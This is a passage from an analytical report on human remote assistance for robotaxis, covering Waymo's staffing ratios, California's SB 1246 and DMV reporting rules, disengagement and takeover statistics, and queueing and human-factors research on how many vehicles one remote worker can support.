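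These calculations also leave out most of the workforce. Waymo told Markey that its remote workers are a relatively small part of the staff behind the fleet. The figure of 70 excludes field crews, depot staff and test drivers. It also excludes ordinary customer service for riders, except where the Event Response Team handles it. The 1.8 minutes therefore measure only remote assistance staffing, and the total human labour in a ride is certainly higher.

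The figures also can't be used to calculate an intervention rate, because they show how long people were on duty, not what they did. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds. The 70 people on duty would then give about 3.5 answers per ride (350 per 1,000 miles) if they were busy all the time, but only about one for every three rides (35 per 1,000 miles) if they were busy a tenth of the time. Many of the answers might also be about dirty seats rather than driving.

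Waymo has good reason to keep workers idle for part of the day, because requests bunch together. It forecasts them by city and time of day so that enough people are available, but it can still run short. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, one call from the city's dispatchers to Waymo stayed on hold for 53 minutes, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. Zoox gives the clearest account of how staffing can limit service. It tracks how busy its remote workers are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available.

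Markey's inquiry does not provide the numbers needed to make a similar calculation for the Chinese operators, because he wrote only to companies operating in the US. Waymo asserts in its letter that some Chinese and American competitors use remote driving, but it gives no staffing figures for them and would clearly benefit from the contrast. The ratio of 43 to one comes from one American company in one month, so it would be unwise to apply it to Baidu or Pony AI.

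### Whether advice counts against autonomy

Markey thinks frequent help would undermine the companies' claims. His office argues that a car that often relies on human guidance still depends heavily on people, even if nobody is steering it remotely. Several companies offered the reassurance that a vehicle will pull over and stop if it can't reach a remote worker in time. Markey's office thinks this shows that the vehicle needs the worker.

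The companies reply that their remote workers advise the vehicles but do not drive them, because the system performs the whole driving task and may ignore the context a worker supplies. Aurora, whose trucks must stay safe even if no specialist responds, compares its remote specialists to the dispatchers who already advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, saying that those dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end, while its own workers deal with a request and move on.

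Much of this dispute arises because "autonomous" can mean either that a car stays safe without human help or that it completes its trip without it. A car that pulls over when nobody answers its request for help can be safe, but it has still failed to take its passenger home. The companies' argument about safety is a good one as long as the car can find a safe place to stop and reliably reject bad advice. Markey's argument is stronger as a point about service, because a fleet whose cars all stopped the first time a request for help went unanswered would be of little use, even if it had few crashes.

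The staffing figures limit Markey's argument, at least for Waymo. With 23 cars in service per worker, remote staff could give their full attention to no more than about 4% of the fleet's driving time, even if they never took a break. But their help may still be important, because a few seconds of advice can decide whether a trip continues. The share of trips that would have ended in a stop had nobody answered would be the most useful number, more so than the request rate Markey asked for.

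### Rules on remote staff

California came close to setting a supervision ratio by law. Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, at first required one remote worker for every three driverless passenger vehicles, and amendments loosened this to one for every five, according to a legislative analysis. If applied to all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles, the looser ratio would have required 600 workers on duty, more than eight times as many as it had. Cortese complained that remote staff are responsible for "dozens of vehicles at a time", in a statement quoted in the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). That matches Waymo's overall ratio of vehicles to workers on duty, although its workers take requests from a pool and are not assigned particular cars.

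The Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended removing the ratio in June. It cited an experiment in which people supervised best with five to seven vehicles, but noted that the same research found higher numbers to be safe. It also argued that a fixed ratio would become outdated as the technology improved. However, the experiment tested continuous observation, which Waymo's remote workers do not do, so it was a poor basis for either side's argument about Waymo's ratio.

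The governor signed the bill without a staffing ratio on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026) requires manufacturers to have enough remote staff to respond immediately whenever a vehicle or an incident needs them, unless a wider telecommunications failure cuts the vehicle off. Manufacturers must also send a technician at once if a vehicle is blocking traffic. The law sets the required response and lets each company decide how many workers it needs, which seems sensible because one request may take five seconds and another an hour.

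The law also distinguishes between driving and advising. Remote drivers must be in the US and hold a licence valid in California, but remote assistants face neither requirement. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the Reason Foundation had criticised an earlier draft for treating the two jobs alike. The law's opening findings still state that public safety requires anyone "providing remote input" to be in the US, but the binding sections do not impose this on assistants, so Waymo can keep its Philippine staff as long as they only advise.

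Existing California rules require a manufacturer to continuously monitor the status of every driverless vehicle on a public road. A person who knows the situation of the whole fleet must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Software can do much of the monitoring, and neither requirement amounts to supervising the driving, but people must be on duty even when no car has requested help.

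Other proposals would go further. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill in Washington, DC, that would let a city agency set ratios of remote operators to vehicles, limit the operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence. At the federal level, Senator Markey introduced a bill in January that would make companies report their mileage and unplanned stoppages (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). In March he asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and promised a further bill on the location and qualifications of remote staff, signal delay and reporting.

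California's new law will produce more data than Markey obtained, but not the figure that all seven companies withheld. The draft that reached the Assembly committee in June would have required monthly counts of how often people had to take control of a vehicle, but the final version does not. Manufacturers must instead file quarterly records of immobilised vehicles, obstructions, crashes and technicians' response times, and the state will publish summaries for each company. The summaries will not include cases where a remote worker's answer kept a car moving.

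## Recorded intervention rates and what they measure

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated vehicles on its public roads to report disengagements, which occur each time a safety driver or the system switches off automated driving. These annual reports are the best-known public source on how often people intervene. The other sources are statements that the robotaxi company Cruise made in 2023, two trends that Motional and Waymo described to Senator Markey, and records of driver takeovers in supervised Teslas. The published rates range from one intervention every few miles to one every 60,000 miles, largely because they measure different kinds of intervention.

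### California's disengagement reports

Autonomous test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in California in the year to 30 November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They covered about 4.5 million miles the year before, including about 550,000 with no safety driver (CollisionWeek, *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half*, 2025), and 9.07 million the year before that (The Robot Report, *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023*, 2024). These changes probably depended more on which companies were testing than on technical progress. Cruise, for example, grounded its whole fleet of nearly 1,000 cars in late 2023.

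*New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a tally by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, gives the latest rates for three companies that together drove about half of the 9 million miles.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

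The California DMV warns that it does not design the reports for comparing companies, so the figures don't show that Zoox's cars are three times as capable as Waymo's. The DMV has also described the reporting requirement in two different ways. Its February announcement defines a disengagement as a takeover prompted by a technology failure or some other concern. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new rules, says the old requirement covered any deactivation of automated driving, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed the wider definition would report many more disengagements. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things.

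Safety drivers also differ in how readily they take over. Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* explains that companies typically tell them to do so whenever they have doubts. What counts as a doubt varies between drivers and between companies, so a company with cautious drivers will look worse. A company that tests on city streets full of pedestrians will also look worse, because those streets are much harder than highways.

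An anonymous Waymo operator told Reuters they stepped in around 30 times a day when cars did not stop fast enough for red lights or traffic, according to Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part*. If the operator's car covered 150 miles in a shift, that was one takeover every five miles. Waymo's reported average improved from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in the figures Robohub discussed in 2019. The operator's experience may not have been typical, and the periods may differ, but the gap is so wide that the two figures probably measure different things.

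If Nuro's disengagements came at random, about a third of the gaps between them would have been longer than 700 miles, even though the average was 646. The average therefore doesn't support Consumer Watchdog's headline claim that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention. Zoox's average is based on only 20 disengagements, so its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000. Nuro's rate did get much worse, from one disengagement per 2,044 miles in 2024 to one per 646, but the totals don't show whether the cause was weaker software, harder routes or a change in how its drivers behaved.

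The most serious limitation is that companies don't have to report disengagements in commercial service. Waymo drove fewer test miles in the whole year than its national fleet drove in one week of February 2026. The 19,234 figure would be the same however much remote assistance Waymo's commercial cars needed.

### What California now requires instead

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that replace disengagement reports with several separate counts (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The DMV says it made the change because the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also acknowledges that commenters on the draft rules wanted the change to avoid the burden of reporting routine deactivations.

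For tests with a driver on board, companies must now report each takeover that responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. Each monthly entry gives the time, place and cause. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules, requires companies to include every such failure, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened. Companies therefore can't use simulations to decide which failures to report. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, used to replay its disengagements in a simulator. But companies still make the first decision about whether a takeover responded to a malfunction or was a precaution, for example when a driver takes over because the car is passing a cyclist too closely.

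For driverless vehicles, the new unit is the immobilisation, a stop in an active travel lane of a public road after which the vehicle cannot continue and somebody must retrieve it, drive it away or drive it remotely. Companies must record how many minutes the vehicle was stopped, what they tried first and how it finally moved. They must also record whether it blocked emergency vehicles and whether other cars from the same fleet stopped within 50 metres at the same time.

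This is close to a count of field recoveries from traffic, although remote driving also qualifies. The form lists a remote assistant's command among the ways a vehicle may have been moved, but a car that drives off after such a command doesn't seem to meet the definition. Companies could differ on whether to count these cars, and there may be many more of them than cars that need a crew.

Companies must also report hard braking during testing, a count that needs no human judgement. They must report any braking by the automated driving system that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Hard braking is not an intervention, since nobody steps in, but different companies' sensors should at least record it in the same way.

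Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the reports a company must file depend on its permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. The DMV's February outline extended immobilisation and mileage reporting to commercial service, which would fill the largest gap in the old records. The reporting duties start 120 days after the rules take effect. Companies must also tell the DMV what triggers a request for remote assistance and how fast staff respond, but the monthly forms have no place to record a request that a worker answered before the car became immobilised.

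### Cruise's remote assistance in 2023

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, disclosed how often its cars received remote assistance, information that all seven of Markey's companies later withheld. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's remote workers had to step in every 2.5 to five miles, according to Michigan Public (2023). Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied on Hacker News that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. Gizmodo quotes his reply and adds that Cruise told CNBC a session typically occurred every four to five miles. Cruise employed one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

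Cruise and the newspaper therefore roughly agreed on how often people became involved, but differed over what those people did. Michigan Public describes workers intervening "to control" the cars, while Cruise maintained that its assistants only gave wayfinding information and did not steer. A company spokesperson added that the cars often started sessions proactively. Some sessions may have made no difference to the trip, but Cruise did not say how many.

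Cruise's figures are roughly consistent with one another. At an average of 15 mph, a car takes 16 to 20 minutes to cover four to five miles, and 2% to 4% of that time is about 20 to 50 seconds per session. An assistant helping 15 to 20 cars at that rate would be busy for 30% to 80% of a shift. Vogt argued that reducing the share further would save little money, which makes sense if the company needed people on hand for busy moments anyway.

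Waymo has a small number of remote workers, but its staffing figures from February 2026 don't rule out remote-help sessions as frequent as Cruise's. Its cars drove about 340 miles for each hour a remote worker was on duty. One 30-second session every 4.5 miles would keep that worker busy for about 38 minutes of the hour, which is demanding but possible.

### Improvements without a rate

Motional gave Markey the most specific evidence of a trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual static obstacles, such as an object blocking a lane. Motional says the share is now about 6% and credits better lane changing and avoidance. The company also trains its software on the paths that its staff review, which may help the software handle similar situations without them.

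A change in the share of requests that concern static obstacles does not show how the total number of requests changed. Suppose Motional's vehicles made 100 requests per 10,000 miles in 2022, of which 90 concerned static obstacles. The table shows three invented outcomes in which that share is 6%.

| Outcome | Static obstacles | Everything else | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 starting point | 90 | 10 | 100 |
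| Other requests stay the same | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 |
| The total stays the same | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Obstacle requests only halve | 45 | 705 | 750 |

In the first outcome the need for assistance falls by 89%, and in the last it rises more than sevenfold. An improvement close to the first seems more likely, because Motional names the skills that improved and there is no obvious reason for so many new requests of other kinds. But a vehicle that gets past simple obstacles may then meet harder problems, and a company may move its fleet to busier streets once the software improves. The letter supports the claim that the vehicles got better at static obstacles, but it doesn't show how often they need help.

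Waymo says in its letter that improvements to the ADS have "materially reduced" requests per mile over time, but it does not give a rate, a starting date or the size of the reduction. The total number of requests could still have grown, since a fleet that halves its rate while quadrupling its mileage makes twice as many. The rate could also fall without the cars driving any better, because some requests are only precautionary and a higher threshold for making them would reduce their number.

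Waymo says the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before a worker answers, which could mean 80% or 99%. Workers would answer one request in five at 80% and one in a hundred at 99%, so for the same request rate, they could be answering 20 times as many requests in the first case as in the second.

### Driver takeovers in supervised Teslas

California's reports give no takeover rate for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) because they exclude systems below Level 3, and this is a Level 2 system that needs an attentive driver. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reports that Tesla recorded no autonomous test miles in the state for the sixth year running, but that count excludes any miles driven with the supervised system.

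The best-known figures come from outside testers and owners, and describe software that Tesla has since replaced. In 2024 the testing firm AMCI drove a supervised Tesla for more than 1,000 miles in Southern California and took over about once every 13 miles. On the FSD Community Tracker, a crowd-sourced site, owners log their miles and takeovers and mark the takeovers they consider critical. In early 2025 the tracker showed several hundred miles between critical takeovers. The two figures are compatible because AMCI counted takeovers of every kind, while the tracker's headline figure included only critical ones.

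Volunteers' logs have a selection bias that more volunteers would not fix. People who log their drives are likely to be enthusiasts, and they choose when to switch the system on. Suppose a group of owners would have 50 critical takeovers in 10,000 miles if they used the system everywhere, but they know which junctions cause trouble and drive those themselves. If this avoids 30 takeovers, the log will show one every 500 miles instead of one every 200. Logs can also make the system look worse than it is, if owners record a frightening drive and forget to record ten dull ones.

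Classing an intervention as "critical" also requires the driver to guess what the car would have done. A nervous driver who brakes early never learns whether the intervention was needed. A driver who trusts the system too much may take over too late or not at all, which makes the recorded rate look better until there is a crash. AMCI's approach avoids some of the selection bias, because its testers were not fans choosing their favourite routes, but 1,000 miles in one region is a small sample. Neither source is a good basis for estimating how often Tesla's driverless taxis need help, because those cars run within narrower limits and have remote staff instead of a driver.

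### How one fleet can have three intervention rates

The published figures differ in both what they count and where the counting took place.

| Figure | What counts as an intervention | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Zoox and Nuro: 646 to 60,682 miles | Switching off automated driving during a test | Commercial service |
| Cruise, 2023: four to five miles | A remote assistance session | Whether the session changed anything |
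| Cruise, 2023: 2% to 4% of the time | Time spent receiving remote assistance | The number of sessions |
| AMCI, 2024: 13 miles | Any takeover by a tester in the driver's seat | Other regions and later software |
| Tesla owners, early 2025: several hundred miles | A takeover the owner considered critical | Drives that nobody logged |

A single fleet running the same software on the same streets can have very different intervention rates, depending on which events are counted. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles in a month. Its cars send 100,000 requests for remote assistance and resolve 95,000 of them before anyone replies. Workers answer the other 5,000. In 4,000 of those cases, the answer confirms what the car already intended, concerns something like a dirty seat, or comes too late for the car to use. In the remaining 1,000, the car accepts advice that changes its plan. Twenty cars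 get stuck and need a field crew.

| Event | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Request sent | 100,000 | 10 |
| Request answered | 5,000 | 200 |
| Advice accepted and plan changed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Field recovery | 20 | 50,000 |

A critic could cite one request for help every 10 miles and the operator one staff visit to a car every 50,000 miles, and both would be correct. The middle figure, 1,000 miles, is probably the most informative about driving decisions, but it would be the hardest for an outsider to obtain.

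The rarest type of intervention can also take up a large share of the labour. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the 5,000 answers take about 42 hours of labour. If each recovery takes two people an hour, the 20 recoveries take 40 hours. An operator that reported only remote assistance or only recoveries would therefore leave out about half of this labour.

The operator could improve any of these rates without improving its service. Setting the cars to wait longer before requesting help would reduce requests, but might leave some cars stuck at a blocked junction for longer. Waiting an hour before sending a crew would reduce recoveries, because some cars would eventually get free or a police officer would move them. Recording how many minutes each car stood still would reveal both changes.

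### What a comparable measure would need

Operators would have to publish these events separately, with common definitions of when each one begins and ends. All seven companies told Markey that they log remote interactions, so most of the data already exist and the obstacle is disclosure. California's immobilisation form is a useful model because it records how long the car stood still, what the company tried and what worked. A similar record for remote assistance would need to include the type of request, whether a worker answered before the car resolved it, whether the car accepted the answer, and whether its plan changed.

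A fair comparison would use rider-only miles and separate city streets from freeways, and ideally good weather from bad. When Waymo took its cars off freeways for two months in 2026, its requests per mile may well have changed for that reason alone. Operators should also report the number of events alongside the rate, because rare events take a lot of driving to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it needs fewer than one field recovery per 50,000 miles, a fleet would have to drive about 150,000 miles without one.

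Even complete logs would not show which of the workers' answers were necessary. An operator could estimate how many were by replaying a random sample of requests in simulation without the worker's answer and counting how many trips end in a stop. The simulator can be wrong about what other drivers would do, so the operator could check its results against real requests that went unanswered because staff were busy or the connection failed. An independent auditor would need access to both sets of records, since the operator has an interest in how they are classified.

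Mines and factories would need intervention rates per operating hour rather than per mile, because some of their machines, such as robots bolted to the floor, don't travel.

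## Models and experiments on supervising many machines

The number of machines one person can support depends on how often each machine needs attention and for how long each time. Even without these figures from the robotaxi companies, models can show how sharply staffing needs change as the figures vary, and experiments give some idea of how people cope with more machines.

### Fan-out

Researchers who study human control of robots call this number the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its user ignores it. Their formula is:

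fan-out = (neglect time + attention time) ÷ attention time

Suppose a driverless car needs 30 seconds of help in every 20 minutes. Its fan-out is 20 ÷ 0.5, or 40. If it needs the same help in every 7.5 minutes, its fan-out drops to 15.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a similar ratio to explain why nobody can drive two ordinary cars at once. A car needs steering almost all the time it is moving, so its fan-out is about one. A factory robot that runs for months after a day of setup has a very high fan-out. They also had groups of eight people race to search simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each person. With robots that stopped at the first obstacle, people kept an average of 1.46 going at a time. With robots that could plan a way round nearby obstacles, the average was 5.11, and it rose to 9.09 in mazes with fewer obstacles. The planning robots and their controls were the same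 in both kinds of maze, so a fan-out measured in one place may not hold in another, and a taxi company could raise its fan-out by avoiding difficult streets.

Attention time also grows with the number of robots, because the user must work out which one needs help and remember what it was doing. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time without users and got figures that were too high, because real users distrusted the robots and didn't always wait until one was stuck before redirecting it.

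Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the fan-out formula. A machine may wait because its operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Fan-out becomes neglect time ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1. In the example above, an average wait of 30 seconds would cut fan-out from 40 to 20.5. In their simulation of military drones, including waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice problems. The reduction was still 36% when the drones carried out their own plans unless the operator objected.

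### A queue of requests

Fan-out treats one person and a set of machines as a unit. Waymo's remote workers instead take requests from a common pool, which is easier to model as a queue. The inputs to this model are requests per hour, handling time and the number of workers on duty.

Take an invented fleet of 829 cars on the road, each sending three requests an hour that take 30 seconds to handle. That makes 2,487 requests an hour, or 20.7 hours of work, so about 21 workers are busy on average. Twenty-one workers would still be too few, because requests don't arrive evenly. Call centres estimate the effect with a formula called Erlang C. If A is the average number of busy workers and N the number on duty, first calculate T = (A^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A). The share of requests that have to wait is then:

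T ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + T)

The average wait is that share times the handling time, divided by (N − A). The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly around their average.

| Requests per car per hour | Workers on duty | Share that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 93% | About 100 seconds |
| 3 | 25 | 28% | 2 seconds |
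| 3 | 35 | 0.3% | Almost none |
| 8 | 35 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 8 | 60 | About 40% | 3 seconds |

Adding four workers cuts the wait from 100 seconds to two seconds. But if each car makes eight requests an hour, the fleet needs 55 people working constantly, and a team of 35 falls behind by about 40 requests a minute. If each car stops until it gets an answer, the backlog eventually levels off, because waiting cars send no new requests. By then, about 300 of the 829 cars are waiting for help or receiving it.

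The team of 35 has one worker for every 24 cars, close to the rough estimate for Waymo's moving cars in February 2026. The same ratio can be more than enough or far too low, depending on how often the cars request help.

Workers also need some slack. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) cites research on drone operators whose performance suffered when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. If the same range applied to the invented fleet at three requests an hour, the fleet would need between 30 and 52 workers, or one for every 16 to 28 cars. The range may well not apply, because answering a car's request is a different job from managing a drone's mission.

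Larger fleets need fewer remote workers per vehicle because random peaks in requests partly cancel out. In *Beyond safety drivers*, Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) estimated peak staffing for US cities if a tenth of vehicles were driverless. New York has 17 times as much driving as Buffalo but would need only eight times as many remote workers, 103 against 13. However, they assumed one ten-minute request per 11,000 miles, the best disengagement rate in California's 2018 test reports. At the rate Cruise reported in 2023, the same driving would create roughly 70 to 230 times as much work. Their headline estimate that one remote worker could replace 14,840 drivers is therefore not much use for planning a taxi service.

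### When many cars need help at once

Erlang C is unreliable when one event affects many cars. In an example from Hampshire and colleagues, the first car to reach a fallen tree requests help, and so do the cars behind it. They allow for such clusters by increasing the randomness of arrivals, which raises New York's requirement from 103 workers to 122. This covers a few fallen trees, but a citywide failure would affect far more cars at once.

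Suppose the traffic signals go dark and all 829 cars in the invented fleet request help within a few minutes. If each answer takes two minutes because the scene is unfamiliar, a team of 35 would need 47 minutes to clear the requests, even with no others coming in. But if each car normally makes three requests an hour, the event adds less than 6% to the day's total work, so it would barely show up in average staffing figures. Waymo faced a real version of this problem during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

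*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) shows the same gap at national scale. If all US driving were automated and each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts would be enough. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If an emergency there left all of them needing a remote driver, the country's operators could help only about one in eight, even with every shift called in.

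Hiring enough people for such a day would mean paying most of them to sit idle for the rest of the year. It is probably cheaper to prevent the requests, for example by programming the cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a stop sign, or by applying one answer to every car blocked by the same tree. Any cars left waiting also need somewhere harmless to stop.

### What happens as the number of vehicles grows

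*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments on remote assistance itself. Twenty-three volunteers guided simulated cars through road works. Between one and four requests arrived at the same time, and the volunteers had two minutes to resolve them all. As the number of requests rose, they missed more of them and left cars waiting longer. Their average workload rating increased from 5.5 out of 20 with one car to 9.5 with four.

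The design of the controls mattered at least as much. Volunteers who chose between paths that the car suggested rated their workload at 6.1 on average, compared with 9.7 when they drew the path with a mouse. Drawing also led to far more missed requests when four cars needed help. A company can therefore raise the number of cars per worker by improving either the cars' software or the workers' controls.

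Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate and report that people were most satisfied with two. The satisfaction finding looks doubtful, because they describe lower scores as better, and two requests scored higher than one. The number of simultaneous requests also differs from the number of cars per worker. In the invented fleet at three requests an hour, a worker with 24 cars would have an average of 0.6 requests open at a time.

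Aviation studies find a similar difference between overseeing machines and directing them. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concludes that an experienced operator can watch the health and status of up to 15 drones, but can manage the missions of no more than three. Saephan and Sadler describe an experiment in which 12 licensed pilots handled radio calls for either four or 12 air taxis. Each call was easy and took slightly less time with 12 aircraft than with four, but there were so many calls that the pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale. A NASA working group has suggested that the number of exceptions needing a person matters more than the number of aircraft, which fits the queue model well.

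### Understanding a scene

A remote worker who takes a request knows nothing about the minutes before it. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* collects experiments on how long drivers take to make sense of a road. People grasp the gist of a picture in a fraction of a second, but they needed seven to 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout of the traffic, and 20 seconds or more to judge other cars' relative speeds. Drivers took around eight seconds to become aware of developing hazards, and those in simulators took about 12 seconds to feel safe taking control.

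Most of these studies were of drivers rather than remote workers, but a remote worker has a poorer view and can't feel the road, so the times are unlikely to be shorter. Remote help can get a stationary car moving again, but it is far too slow to prevent a sudden collision.

To get round this, Hampshire and colleagues propose that the car predict trouble 10 to 30 seconds ahead. The control centre would simulate several ways the scene might develop, and different people would answer each one in advance. The car could then use the stored answer that matched what actually happened. Laboratory work on simple tasks has produced group responses in under 0.3 seconds, but nobody has shown that the method works in traffic. It would also need a lot of labour, since one request could occupy a whole group. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) model the resulting queue, in which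 tasks arrive in large batches, and still find remote centres substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

### Losing attention

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Someone watching a reliable driverless car has much the same task, but the events they need to notice are even rarer.

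Recent vehicle experiments rarely last long enough to test whether people stay alert through a long shift. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 students and researchers to monitor a simulated car or drone. Compared with screens alone, a vest that vibrated on the side where a hazard was approaching improved their awareness without adding to their workload. But the hazards came after about ten seconds in every trial, so participants had no time to get bored. They also rated their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that such ratings follow confidence more closely than knowledge. The vest may well be useful, but the experiment doesn't show that it would keep someone alert for a whole shift.

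### Steering with delayed video

Remote drivers see the road with a delay. The Office of Senator Markey cites 300 milliseconds as the danger level, a figure from a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues. Most later studies also found that problems start at around 200 to 300 milliseconds. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate between those two values.

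In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) tested shorter delays. Twenty-nine students drove a simulated city route with pedestrians, overtaking and traffic lights. Raising the delay from 50 to 150 milliseconds made no significant difference to their speed, errors or workload. There were no crashes at 50 milliseconds and three in each of the two conditions at 150. With so few drivers, the difference could easily be chance, but the study is also too small to show that 150 milliseconds is safe. The paper also reviews an experiment with a 500-millisecond delay, in which drivers slowed by 30% and strayed from their path about two and a half times as far.

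These experiments measure the full delay between an event on the road and the vehicle's response, whereas the companies gave Markey one-way delays. Motional's full delay is 380 milliseconds. If Waymo's delay is the same in both directions, its median full delay is about 300 milliseconds for US staff and 500 for staff abroad. Delays this long would make remote driving difficult, though neither company says it drives its vehicles remotely.

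The vehicle itself also adds delay. In the road test described in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the steering took up to 750 milliseconds to respond, and the researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h (12 mph). Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving seems sensible given these results.

### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating most of a job can make the remainder harder. Operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't work out how to automate. They have to take over in the most difficult situations, when their skills have faded from lack of use and they have little sense of what the system has been doing. The rest of the time their main duty is to monitor the system, which people do badly. Operators of more reliable systems get less practice, so they need more training.

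Bainbridge was writing about people who watch one process, such as the controllers of a chemical plant. The controllers of driverless mines do a roughly similar job. A pool of remote workers who respond to requests avoids part of the problem, because nobody has to watch a car that is driving normally. The workers also get plenty of practice. In the invented fleet at three requests an hour, each of the 35 workers would answer about 71 requests an hour.

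Most of that practice would be on easy cases, though. If one request in 10,000 were difficult, the fleet would produce about six difficult requests a day. Covering 35 posts around the clock takes nearly 150 employees, so each would meet a difficult case about once every three and a half weeks. Better software removes the easy requests first, and the shrinking share of static obstacles among Motional's requests is consistent with this. A company can send the hard cases to a small specialist team, as Waymo does with collisions, and rehearse them in simulation.

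Another weakness of request-driven work is that nobody looks when the car fails to detect that it is in trouble, because it sends no request. Bainbridge's plant operators faced this problem to a lesser degree. A person watching continuously might have noticed the flood water that a Waymo car drove into in Texas, although such watching is generally unreliable. Giving up continuous monitoring is still probably right for a large fleet, but safety then depends on how well the car detects its own limits.

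Workers may also come to approve whatever the car suggests. Cummings and Mitchell list complacency and biased decisions among the known problems with automation. The experiment by Colley and colleagues can't show how serious this problem is for remote assistance, because the simulated car always offered at least one correct path, and a worker's judgement matters most when every suggestion is wrong.

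### Volunteers and professionals

Most of these experiments used students or young researchers. The volunteers who guided cars through road works were 24 years old on average, had no experience of remote control and played video games for 13 hours a week. The students who drove with delayed video had about six minutes of practice, compared with Motional's 60 days of training. Professionals might therefore handle more vehicles than the volunteers did, but they might also do worse late in one of Aurora's twelve-hour shifts, or after months in which almost every request was trivial. Sessions of an hour or two are too short to test for either effect.

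Motivation is also hard to reproduce in experiments. Olsen and Wood found that some of their first paid volunteers waited for the session to end. When the researchers offered cash prizes, fan-out rose considerably even though the robots had not changed. A professional has a job to keep and knows that a real passenger is in the car, which could make them more careful but also slower.

The comparisons within each experiment are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. Professionals, too, quite likely find it easier to choose a path than to draw one, and miss more requests when four arrive together. To learn whether a trained worker can support ten cars or 40, researchers would need the companies' own logs, which could show how response times and mistakes change with the number of open requests and the hour of the shift.

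## Crash statistics for driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless taxi companies in the United States have to report their crashes but can keep their intervention logs private, so outsiders know much more about how safely the cars drive than about how much human help they get. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with no human driver on board, and had three crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 58 such crashes over the same distance in the same places, which makes its cars' total 95% lower. Much of the argument is about whether that estimate is right.

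### How to build a comparison

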